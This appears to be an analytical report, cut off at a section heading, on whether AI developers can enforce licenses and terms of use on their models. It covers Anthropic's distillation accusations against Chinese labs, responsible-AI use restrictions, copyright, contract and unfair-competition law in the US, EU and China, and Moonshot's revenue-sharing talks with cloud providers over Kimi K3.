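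Enforcement was easy in this case because OpenAI used accounts that Anthropic could identify, so Anthropic didn't have to sue or prove any loss. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, within a week of the report, so losing access to Claude evidently didn't delay the release much.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had shown that it would restrict access even when a customer had not breached its terms. When the press reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for the company to be selling Claude to OpenAI. A company that builds on someone else's account-based model can lose access to it because of who might buy the company.

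### The distillation allegations

Closing accounts works less well against customers who hide their identity. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. It said the accounts had generated more than 16 million exchanges, in breach of its terms of service and regional limits.

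Anthropic's next report on the subject, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), described much larger numbers. It attributed new campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gave minimum counts for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those counts.

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
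| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Together they total about 190 million exchanges. The periods differ so much in length that the totals are a poor guide to who did the most. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. Anthropic may have measured DeepSeek during an unusually busy two weeks, or DeepSeek's full total may be several times larger. Better detection may also explain part of the apparent growth since February.

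Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, the Chinese developers that put size thresholds on their models, are all among the seven. They ask other companies to respect their licenses while being accused of ignoring Anthropic's terms. Moonshot's position is the most awkward, because its license requires large products built on K3 to display the model's name, and Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's.

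American officials have made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, in a joint advisory by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Five of the six are also on Anthropic's list. StepFun appears only in the advisory, and Xiaomi and SenseTime only in Anthropic's report. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling OpenAI's models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

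The Chinese government has responded more prominently than the companies have. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones. Now Finance's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」* reported that the foreign ministry rejected Anthropic's September report as a distortion of the facts and a smear on China. When Anthropic made an earlier accusation against Alibaba in June, the state-run Global Times asked Alibaba for comment but received no response before publishing its story.

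*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of the Chinese company SenseTime's research institute, who accused Anthropic of trying to stop others from advancing the way it had. In September, Anthropic accused SenseTime of distillation too.

The commerce ministry's defense of distillation does not address the main accusation. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method and notes that frontier developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to companies that distill a competitor's model without permission, and to the fake accounts and stolen payment cards that make this possible. Fortune (2026) described the dispute as being about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. By Anthropic's account, much of the conduct would be fraud even if its terms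 had no competitor clause.

It is less certain how much the distillation helped than whether it happened. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, a Trump administration technology official, alleged that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest generally available model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quickly objected that there was no evidence, and some credited K3's quality to Moonshot's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

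Anthropic's September report weakens the first objection, since it gives counts, dates and a description of how Moonshot collected training data. But it only partly supports Kratsios, because most of the customer requests it says Moonshot forwarded went to an older line of models, Opus. It also doesn't show how much worse K3 would have been without those requests. Anthropic says its own experiments improved a model significantly with fewer exchanges than the developers collected. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for export controls against China, and outsiders can't inspect its logs.

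Anthropic's other stated reason for its ban is safety. A distilled model can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy American models' hacking skills before it released GLM-5.3. Zhipu later delayed the release of that model's weights because of its hacking skills. If Anthropic is right, an effective competitor clause would have had some safety benefit, even though Anthropic also gains commercially from it.

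The terms gave Anthropic grounds to ban accounts, but bans alone didn't stop the copying. After Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon resumed through other accounts. The terms may not even bind some of the companies. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, so SenseTime may never have agreed to the terms.

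Technical defenses seem to have achieved more than bans alone. Claude now summarizes its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes the transcripts less useful for training, and Anthropic can require suspicious customers to prove their identity. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from early evidence that newer methods had cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. The true reduction may be smaller, because Anthropic can count only the collection it detects, but even a large error would leave a bigger effect than bans alone had achieved. Most of these defenses are available only to a developer that runs the model itself.

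### Forbidden uses that travel with the weights

Developers who publish weights can't monitor what people do with them, so some use licenses that require anyone who shares the model to pass on the same restrictions on its use. The responsible-AI license, or RAIL, is the best-developed version of this idea. BigScience, an international research collaboration, used one for its language model BLOOM in 2022, and the image generator Stable Diffusion came out under a similar license that year.

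BLOOM's license works as follows:

1. BigScience grants everyone broad rights to use, modify, share and sell the model, free of charge and whatever their size.
2. An attachment lists forbidden uses. They include harming minors, giving medical advice, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime.
3. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must put those restrictions into their own agreement with the recipient, as terms that they can enforce.
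4. The recipient has the same duty toward the next user.

Suppose a company fine-tunes BLOOM to summarize patient records and sells the result to clinics. It can charge for its version and keep the new weights secret, though a license like the GPL would not allow that secrecy. But its contract with the clinics must include the BLOOM license's list of banned uses. If a clinic then uses the software to advise patients on their treatment, it exceeds the license. The software company could act under its contract, and BigScience could claim that the use was unlicensed, if a court accepted that the license is enforceable.

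BigScience also reserves the right to restrict a violator's use remotely. But the clinic runs its copy on its own computers, and BigScience has no way to turn it off.

RAIL is clearer about distillation than most of the threshold licenses. BLOOM's license counts a model as a derivative if its maker trained it on BLOOM's output to perform similarly to BLOOM. The maker may compete with BLOOM but has to pass on the license's list of forbidden uses.

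Responsible-AI licenses spread quickly at first. Daniel McDuff and colleagues estimated that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted licenses with use restrictions by the end of 2023. They counted Llama 2's license among these, and Klyman reports that more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face used that license by early 2024. These figures overstate how many developers deliberately chose the restrictions, because anyone who publishes a fine-tuned version of a model like Stable Diffusion has to keep the original's restrictions. A single popular model can therefore add thousands of repositories to the count.

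Google and Meta dropped their binding lists of forbidden uses, along with their other custom terms, when they adopted Apache 2.0 for their open models in 2026.

The lists of prohibited uses vary widely. Klyman found 127 distinct restrictions across the 30 policies, 12 of them from developers that released their main model's weights. Twenty-six policies explicitly prohibited disinformation and 26 prohibited harassment, but only seven mentioned weapons and seven surveillance. Klyman counted policies as sharing a restriction only where their wording was nearly identical, so some of the other policies may cover weapons under a broader ban on causing harm. A company that combines several models still has to comply with several different lists.

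Most of these restrictions have little effect on who leads in AI. A ban on harassment barely affects Google or a small startup, because neither plans to build products for harassing people. A ban on military use could matter more, because governments are large customers and some see AI as part of a race between countries.

### Copies that nobody can recall

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. Some of the researchers worked at institutions under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army. They had fine-tuned the model to answer military questions and intended it to help gather intelligence and support operational decisions.

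Meta's acceptable-use policy forbids military applications and espionage. The company told Reuters that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorized and against its policy. It also said that a single, outdated model mattered little when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. The case is therefore weak evidence that Llama helped the Chinese military much. It is better evidence that the policy is hard to enforce, since the project came to light through the researchers' own paper. A team that published nothing could have done the same work without Meta finding out.

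Meta could have terminated the researchers' license, which would have obliged them to delete the files. xAI's terms for Grok 2 are stricter. The license ends automatically if the user breaches it, and the user must then delete every copy and derivative. xAI also calls the license "revocable", so it may claim a right to withdraw it from users who have not breached it. But the model's Hugging Face page recently showed 7,813 downloads in a month, ten compressed versions and seven fine-tuned versions. If xAI took down the page, the copies on other people's computers would keep working.

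The same problem makes a competitor clause much weaker in a license for open weights than in the terms for an account. Anthropic could count Alibaba's exchanges because they passed through Anthropic's servers. A company that downloads Grok 2 can generate 151 million answers on its own machines, and xAI would have no record of them. To prove a breach, xAI would need an informant, a careless publication or telltale similarities in the rival's model.

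Klyman warns that strict enforcement of use policies can shut out researchers and block beneficial uses. Someone studying how models respond to dangerous requests may look much like someone who wants the dangerous answers, so a company that closes accounts on suspicion will sometimes close a researcher's. Downloadable weights remove that risk for researchers, but also for the people the policy was meant to stop.

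Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let US defense agencies and their contractors use Llama for national security work, despite its general ban on military uses. The Chinese researchers still had their copies of the model files after this change.

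## Would a court enforce these terms?

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a developer can enforce a license for published model weights. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley found that developers had closed some accounts but had never sought money or a court order from anyone who broke their terms. They suspect that developers hold back because many of the terms may be unenforceable under US law.

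Whether a court would enforce the terms depends largely on how the company got the model. Moonshot would have a strong claim against a cloud provider that signed a revenue-sharing deal for Kimi K3 and then refused to pay. Its claim would be weak if the company had found a copy of K3 on a stranger's page and never agreed to any terms.

### Does copyright protect weights?

US copyright requires a human author. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office announced that it would not register material that a machine produces without creative input from a person, and that a prompt is often not enough. For example, someone who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare doesn't choose the rhymes or the words. Much of what a model produces therefore has no copyright, and where it does, the user has a better claim to it than the developer. OpenAI's terms assign to users whatever rights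 the company has in the output.

Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to weights. A developer chooses the training data and the method, but the training program, not a person, sets a particular weight to 0.1 instead of 1.2. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and a model's weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

The best counterargument comes from ordinary software. In 1983 a US appeals court held, in Apple v. Franklin, that copyright covers object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't easily read it. Weights are also numbers in a file, and a company that downloads K3 copies the whole file. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code still carries the programmer's expression because it is a translation of text the programmer wrote, while training has no such text to translate.

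Their answer is convincing for a model that learned mostly from web pages. It is less convincing for the later stages of training, when a developer may write thousands of example answers to give the model a certain character. Even then, a program sets the weights using the examples people wrote.

A developer could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data or in the software that comes with the model. But the Supreme Court held in 1991 that an ordinary telephone directory was not creative enough for copyright, and selecting everything on the internet is not very creative either. The software is probably copyrighted, but users can usually run the weights with someone else's software, so they don't need to copy the developer's.

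Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, also consider copyright in weights unlikely, but note that there is "no settled precedent". They cite Henderson and Lemley for this, so their paper adds little independent support.

### What a license loses without copyright

Open-source licenses are enforceable through copyright law, as Jacobsen v. Katzer showed in 2008. Robert Jacobsen ran an open-source software project for controlling model trains. A company owned by Matthew Katzer copied some of its files into a commercial product and left out the credits that the license required. A federal appeals court held that the credits could be a condition of the permission to copy. Anyone who ignored such a condition was copying without permission, so Jacobsen could sue for copyright infringement even though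 he gave the software away.

Some license terms are only promises, which lawyers call covenants. Breaking one breaches the contract but does not infringe copyright. In MDY v. Blizzard (2010), another appeals court held that World of Warcraft's ban on bots was a covenant, because a player who used a bot did nothing that copyright law reserves for the game's maker.

Most threshold clauses look like conditions. Meta gives a company with more than 700 million users no rights until Meta grants it a license, and Mistral withdraws all rights from a company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Hosting a model means copying its weights onto servers, and copyright controls copying. If copyright did cover weights, a threshold clause would therefore be fairly easy to enforce. A ban on harassment would be harder to enforce, because it restricts what users do with the model, and the license otherwise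 allows them to copy it.

If copyright does not cover model weights, anyone who has the files may copy them without the developer's permission, unless they have promised not to. The developer therefore has to rely on a contract.

### Who has agreed to the contract?

US courts generally enforce terms that a user accepts by clicking a button, known as clickwrap. They generally don't enforce terms that are only posted on a website, known as browsewrap. A page that says signing in means accepting the terms falls in between.

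Developers can easily meet this standard. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) studied 86 AI tools and found that all of them had terms attached. Meta's official Llama download requires users to click to accept the license. But people often re-upload models elsewhere with the license changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of those copies hasn't clicked to accept anything.

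Standard open-source licenses, by contrast, give permission to everyone and don't require anyone to accept them, as Chae and colleagues explain. That works when copyright covers the licensed material. Moonshot's license for Kimi K2 is the MIT License with a display rule added. If copyright doesn't cover K2's weights, Moonshot would have to show that a company knew about the rule and accepted it by using the model. A large company with a legal department could hardly claim that it never saw the license, but it could still argue that it didn't agree to the rule.

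Use policies on separate web pages are weaker still. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found use policies for only 21.2 percent. They left out Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen because neither the models' information pages nor their licenses mention it. Most Qwen models in the sample use Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights without the policy's limits, so a user could reasonably rely on the license and ignore the policy.

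Unlike copyright, which binds everyone, a contract also binds only the people who made it. Suppose a startup accepts a license, downloads the model and gives a copy to a bank that has promised the developer nothing. This is especially likely with open-weight licenses, because they let people share the model. A license can require the startup to pass on its terms, but if the startup forgets, the developer has a contract claim against the startup and probably none against the bank.

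### Can federal law override the contract?

A court might not enforce the terms even against a company that clicked "I Accept." The US Copyright Act bars states from creating rights equivalent to copyright, and contracts are enforced under state law, so the Act may override a claim that the company broke the license. Lawyers call this preemption, and courts disagree about how far it reaches.

ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996) is the leading case for the developers. ProCD sold a telephone database on CDs, charging businesses more than consumers. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and sold access to the data online, though the license forbade it. The appeals court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings but enforced the license anyway. It reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright because a contract binds only the parties to it, while copyright binds everyone.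 A threshold clause resembles ProCD's license, since both give most people better terms than commercial users.

ML Genius v. Google (2022), however, suggests a court might refuse to enforce these terms. Genius, a website where fans write out song lyrics, accused Google of breaching the site's terms by showing its transcriptions in search results. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it couldn't sue for copyright infringement. The appeals court for New York threw out the contract claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which copyright law governs. Henderson and Lemley consider this "almost exactly the same scenario" as a developer trying to stop a rival from training on its model's output.

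Copyright law can defeat a claim over something that has no copyright, because Congress left some material free for anyone to use. That freedom wouldn't mean much if every company could restore its exclusive rights with a click-through page.

Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco took this reasoning further in X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024). The social network X had sued Bright Data, which collected and sold public posts. Alsup held that X was using its terms to build a "private copyright system" over posts that belonged to its users. He objected to standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people, but said he was not concerned with a contract that two sophisticated companies negotiate at arm's length.

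Alsup's decision doesn't bind other courts, but it matters for Llama because Meta's license specifies California law and courts. Henderson and Lemley consider the appeals courts for New York and for the region around Ohio and Michigan the most willing to override contracts, "and perhaps" the one that covers California.

A license that requires payment is more likely to survive a preemption challenge than one that only forbids copying. Courts usually uphold promises to pay, even where they otherwise readily find preemption.

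Developers also have reason to fear winning in court, because many of them train on web pages whose terms forbid it. If OpenAI persuaded a court to enforce terms of use strictly, website owners could cite the ruling against OpenAI.

### How a ban on rivals can backfire

If a developer does have a copyright, it can still lose the power to enforce it by using its license to suppress competition. This defense, called copyright misuse, comes from Lasercomb v. Reynolds (1990). Lasercomb made software for designing the steel dies that cut cardboard, and its standard license forbade customers to write competing software for 99 years. The defendants had plainly copied the program and hadn't signed the version of the license that contained the ban, but the appeals court refused to enforce the copyright as long as the misuse continued.

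A similar clause could endanger a whole model license. Suppose Meta sued a cloud provider for infringing its copyright in Llama 3 by ignoring the 700 million threshold. The provider could ask the court not to enforce the copyright at all, because the license also bans using Llama 3 to improve other language models. Llama 3.1 doesn't have this problem because Meta had dropped the ban by then, but xAI's Grok 2 does.

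Meta's ban was milder than Lasercomb's because companies could still build rival models without using Llama, whereas Lasercomb's customers couldn't write rival software at all. But in Alcatel v. DGI (1999), a court also found misuse in a narrower restriction. The license allowed customers to run telephone software only on the seller's own equipment, which gave the seller control over hardware that its copyright didn't cover.

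The misuse defense often fails, too. Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup, copied case summaries from its competitor Westlaw to train a search tool. The trial court "gave short shrift" to Ross's misuse defense, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. An appeals court later also ruled against Ross but stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Westlaw's copyright was much stronger than a copyright in weights would be, because its editors wrote the summaries themselves.

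A competitor clause is legally vulnerable whether or not copyright protects the model's weights. If it does, the clause may count as copyright misuse and stop the developer from enforcing that copyright. If it doesn't, the misuse defense is unavailable because it applies only to copyright claims, but preemption may defeat the contract.

### Three companies in court

Consider first a social network that had a billion users in June 2023. One of its engineers downloads Llama 2 from Meta's website and clicks "I Accept", and the company builds the model into its app without asking for a license. Meta would have to prove:

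1. that the engineer had authority to accept terms for the company
2. that the company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023
3. that the company used the model
4. what this cost Meta

The first three should be manageable, since large social networks usually publish their user numbers. The fourth is harder because Meta has no price list for this license, and the network could argue that Meta lost no fee because it would have refused to sell the license. Meta could use the same uncertainty to ask for a court order instead, since courts are more willing to order a company to stop when money is a poor remedy, such as when nobody can calculate the loss.

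Moonshot has better evidence of a price because it has reportedly sought a share of up to 30 percent from cloud companies. If a host accepted K3's license and then earned $50 million from the model without a separate agreement, Moonshot's loss on that basis would be up to $15 million. But an opening demand is weak evidence, because the host could say that nobody would have paid it. A signed deal with a similar host would be much more persuasive.

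A copyright would help in both cases. The developer could claim the company's profits from the infringement and could more easily get a court order to stop it. US law offers fixed damages as an alternative, but these would matter much less to a cloud company because they are at most $150,000 per work, and a model would probably count as one work. Meta would also have to apply to register its copyright before suing, so the Copyright Office would have to consider whether weights qualify.

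If a company downloads K3 from a page where someone has posted it without the license, the company has no contract with Moonshot, so Moonshot would have to prove that it owns a copyright in the weights. Moonshot could instead sue the person who posted the weights, but an individual probably couldn't pay the damages, and the company would keep the model. Henderson and Lemley think the developer might have a claim against the uploader if that person and the company had worked together to get around the contract, but they doubt such a claim would often succeed.

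Meta has already seen how hard it is to pursue copies. In March 2023 it sent copyright takedown requests to websites hosting the original Llama without authorization. Some recipients contested the requests, the copies kept spreading, and Meta gave up. US law also forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, but public downloads don't have such locks.

Finally, suppose a large cloud provider signs a separate agreement to share its K3 revenue and then stops paying. To recover the unpaid amount, Moonshot would need to prove only what the agreement says, what the provider earned and what it paid. The agreement would probably let Moonshot inspect the provider's accounts. Preemption is unlikely to help the provider, because it promised to pay in a negotiated contract.

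Even if the provider could have taken the model for free, as it might argue, its payment also bought freedom from a lawsuit whose outcome nobody could predict, and perhaps technical help or certified-host status.

The public license can therefore be useful to Moonshot even if a court might not enforce it, because it gives large companies a reason to sign something that a court would. How much they will pay depends partly on how they rate their chances. Suppose a provider thinks that Moonshot has a 40 percent chance of winning $15 million, and that fighting the case would cost $2 million. It should be willing to pay up to $8 million to avoid the suit:

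0.4 × $15 million + $2 million = $8 million

If a court ruled that weights have no copyright, the provider would lower its estimate and its offer.

### Is a threshold clause safer than the other restrictions?

A threshold clause is probably safer than a competitor clause. It has less to fear from copyright misuse, and its purpose can simply be to get paid. (Antitrust law, which can also limit whom a dominant company may exclude, raises separate issues.)

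It is less clear whether a court would more readily enforce a threshold clause or a use restriction. A ban on impersonating people or writing malicious code protects the public, so Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be more willing to treat it as different from copyright. But the developer may be unable to show that it lost anything, as a reader pointed out in a comment on SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"*. When someone uses a model to harass a stranger, the stranger suffers the harm, so the developer's damages are likely to be zero. The developer could still ask the court to order the user to stop. With a threshold clause, it can at least argue that it lost a license fee.

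Henderson and Lemley's discussion of licenses that forbid commercial use is the best guide to how courts might treat thresholds. They think courts that follow ProCD would almost certainly uphold such a license, because it works much like a demand for payment. Judge Alsup might not, since he held against X its wish to charge for public data. They also point out that a company that wants money can ask for it, while a ban on commercial use excludes businesses even if they would pay.

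By that reasoning, the safest threshold is one with a price attached. The image generator Midjourney's terms of service, for example, required companies with more than $1 million in yearly revenue to subscribe to one of its more expensive plans to own the images they made. Meta's and Mistral's thresholds are the least safe, since each can refuse a large company for any reason. Moonshot doesn't state a price but invites companies to negotiate.

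Moonshot's clause has a different weakness. It applies to companies that sell access to models, as Moonshot does, so a defendant could argue that it is a restriction on competitors with a revenue test added. Mistral's threshold would be easier to defend on this point because it applies equally to banks, retailers and rival developers.

### What happens when the wording is vague

Vague wording rarely makes a contract void. A court usually picks the most reasonable meaning, and if two meanings are equally reasonable, it tends to choose the one worse for whoever wrote the contract. California and China both have this rule in their civil codes. Developers write their licenses alone, so they bear most of the risk from vague wording.

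A court would probably read GLM-5.3's undefined "affiliates" as companies under common control, which is what the word usually means in business contracts. That reading would almost certainly include a cloud provider's wholly owned subsidiary, but probably not a startup in which the provider holds 30 percent of the shares and has no other power. The two sides might also dispute whether the Chinese or the English version governs. But this uncertainty matters mainly to borderline companies, not to a group like Amazon.

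Moming Duan gives the example of a developer who uses Kimi K2 only to clean training data. A court would have good reason to decide that K2 "is used for" the dataset and not for the resulting product. Moonshot would also have to find out that the developer had cleaned the data with K2, and prove it.

A developer can also lose its copyright claim if a term is vague. In the World of Warcraft case, the court said that courts should, where possible, read an unclear term as a promise instead of a condition, which would leave the developer with only a contract claim. Apart from its vagueness, K2's display rule is much like the credit requirement in the model-train case, which the court treated as a condition. Without a copyright claim, Moonshot would have to show how much money it lost because a label was missing.

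### Europe: weak property rights, stronger contracts

Publishing a model's weights ends any trade secret in them, in both Europe and the United States, so a developer has to look for another property right. The European Union, unlike the United States, grants a property right in databases that took a substantial investment to make, even if they aren't creative.

Model weights don't fit the EU's database right well. The law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access one by one, and a single weight means nothing without the others. The EU's highest court has also held that the right covers investment in collecting existing material, while training creates new numbers. The right is also largely limited to makers based in the EU, so Mistral might be able to claim it, but Meta, Moonshot and Zhipu could not.

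European contract law is more promising for developers. In 2015, the same court ruled in a case about a website that had collected Ryanair's flight prices in breach of the airline's terms. It held that if neither copyright nor the database right covers a database, EU database law doesn't stop its owner from restricting its use by contract. A company that clicked to accept a license would therefore find it harder to use something like the preemption defense in Europe. The developer would still have to show that the company had agreed.

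Two recent German rulings might seem to help developers claim copyright in weights. In November 2025 a Munich court largely upheld a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, over lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorized (Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). In July 2026 another Munich ruling held that songs memorized in a model on German servers are infringing copies, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*. A British court had taken the opposite view of weights in a case against Stability AI, The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports.

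But these cases concern other people's songs and pictures, and a file can contain a copy of someone's song without being a creative work of the company that made the file. The German approach could also make an open model riskier to use. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that if weights contain a copy of a protected work, a company that downloads them to its own server makes another copy, and a license from Meta or Moonshot wouldn't give that company the songwriter's permission.

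Developers could try to use this by training a model to memorize text they wrote themselves, so that anyone who copied the weights would copy that text too. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a developer would argue this in court, because authors who sue AI companies make the same argument about their own books.

### China: protection without copyright or a contract

Chinese courts have found a way to protect models without relying on copyright or a contract. In June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, introduced an effect that turned people's faces into cartoon characters. Seven weeks later a company called Yiruike launched a very similar one. Douyin sued for more than 5 million yuan.

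The Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin on March 31, 2025, under unfair competition law rather than copyright law (National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025)). Douyin had spent a lot of money on training, and the court held that the model's structure and weights gave Douyin a competitive advantage that the law protects. It also held that Yiruike had breached business ethics by taking them.

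The court also made copying easier to prove. *科技法治典型案例集*, an official casebook from Beijing, reports that experts found the two models nearly identical, including flaws in the pictures they produced. Yiruike said that an outside firm had developed its model independently, but it never provided training records to support this, so the court concluded that it had copied Douyin's. Douyin received 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan for its costs. The total, about $220,000, was less than a third of what it had asked for.

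China doesn't have binding precedent in the American sense. But the Supreme People's Court publishes lists of model cases to help courts reach consistent decisions, and it included the case in a list in September 2025 (National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025)).

Douyin had not offered its weights to the public, so the ruling doesn't settle what happens when a developer publishes a model and a company ignores the license. A closer case in the Beijing casebook involved a company that had recorded 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech for training AI and published 200 hours of it under an open license. A second company offered those 200 hours on its own website to attract members. The courts found that the collection was not original enough for copyright and that publication had ended any trade secret. They still ruled against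 the second company for unfair competition, treating its failure to follow the open license as important evidence that it had breached business ethics.

The same reasoning could apply to weights. Moonshot could argue that a Chinese cloud company that sells K3 without an agreement is profiting unfairly from Moonshot's investment, even if the company got the files from someone else and never accepted the license. This seems to be the most favorable legal route for a developer that has published its weights.

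Unfair competition law has limits, however. The casebook warns that it is no "master key" for new technology and that courts should allow similarities that come from publicly known methods. The award in the speech case was only 102,300 yuan, or about $14,000, which wouldn't deter a cloud company. The companies Moonshot most wants to charge include Microsoft, Amazon and Google. It would have the best chance of collecting from them in the United States, where its claim would depend on unsettled copyright and contract law.

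## Do large companies comply without being sued?

At least one of the largest cloud companies appears to have agreed to pay for Kimi K3 without being sued. By September 21, 2026, Amazon had begun selling access to the model on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, and Chinese media reported that Moonshot would get a share of the revenue. Google rents customers the hardware to run K3 but doesn't seem to sell access to the model itself, which may be another way of complying.

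Companies have followed the older display rule less reliably. Among the many small developers who modify and republish models, license terms often disappear altogether.

### What Moonshot asked the clouds for

Moonshot's request for up to 30 percent of K3 revenue matched the terms it had given other major customers, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026). Some smaller cloud platforms had already signed similar agreements. In July, Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, said it had a revenue-sharing deal with Moonshot but didn't disclose the split. Alibaba, a Moonshot investor, was seeking such deals for its own new open model.

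In late August the three American companies and Moonshot still disagreed about how to split the revenue, who could see which data, and how to check token counts. Cloud customers usually pay by the token, so Moonshot's share of the revenue depends on an accurate count. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* points out that the company that counts the tokens also owes the money. If a cloud company made $100 million in K3 sales and reported only $90 million, Moonshot would lose $3 million at a 30 percent share.

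The two sides could disagree even if both were honest. A cloud provider might give new customers free credits, or bundle K3 with storage and other models at one discounted price. The contract would have to specify how much of that price counts as K3 revenue.

The Next Web says data access is the issue most likely to decide the talks, because business customers will ask whether a Chinese company can see their prompts. Detailed logs would make Moonshot's audits easier but reveal more about those customers. An independent auditor who saw only token counts and invoices could probably satisfy both sides. US officials were also threatening to blacklist Moonshot, which was a harder problem because no contract between the companies could settle it.

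### How the talks turned out

Of the three, Chinese media have named only Amazon as having a deal. On September 21, TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* reported that Bedrock had added K3 and that the rumored revenue sharing had taken effect. Yicai's *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (2026) followed eleven minutes later in nearly the same words, so the two probably share a source. Both report that payments depend on how much customers use the model, and that Alibaba's cloud has a similar arrangement. Neither gives Moonshot's percentage, so Amazon may have bargained it down to well below 30%.

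The timing also suggests that Amazon waited for permission. Moonshot launched Kimi K2.5 on January 27, 2026, according to AWS's *Kimi K2.5*, under a license that required only displaying a name. Bedrock offered it two weeks later, on February 10 (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026). K3 reached Bedrock about eight weeks after Moonshot released its weights. The clause may explain only part of the extra delay, since K3 is nearly three times the size of K2.5 and much more controversial in Washington.

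During those weeks, customers could run K3 themselves on machines rented from Amazon's cloud. HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS* describes two ways to do this.

Microsoft's customers got K3 much sooner through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported on July 30, three days after Moonshot published the weights, that Fireworks was offering the model on Microsoft's Foundry platform. If Fireworks runs the model, Microsoft could argue that it only passes requests along and isn't using K3 itself. But Microsoft was still negotiating with Moonshot a month later, which suggests that it wanted to host K3 directly or wasn't sure the argument would work.

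Google published instructions for running K3 on its cloud and told customers to make sure their use complied with Moonshot's license. Google Cloud also thanked Moonshot for its "close collaboration", so Moonshot evidently didn't object.

Google doesn't appear to have gone further and run K3 for its customers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list new models that Google runs for customers, including Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in August and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in October, but list no such service for K3 through November 23. Google had previously run an older Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, so it had no general objection to hosting Moonshot's models. GLM-5.2's MIT license costs a host nothing. K3's price or the threat of a blacklist may have deterred Google.

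| Cloud | How customers can get K3 | What is known about a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Rented hardware from the start, then Bedrock by September 21 | Chinese media report revenue sharing, percentage unknown |
| Microsoft | Through Fireworks from July 30 | In talks in August |
| Google | Rented hardware | In talks in August |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba's own model service | Chinese media report a similar arrangement |

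TMTPost said Moonshot was bringing revenue sharing to the world's three largest cloud providers, but gave details only for Amazon. None of this shows that the companies thought a court would enforce the license. They may have thought a deal would cost less than testing the license in court.

### Renting out hardware instead of the model

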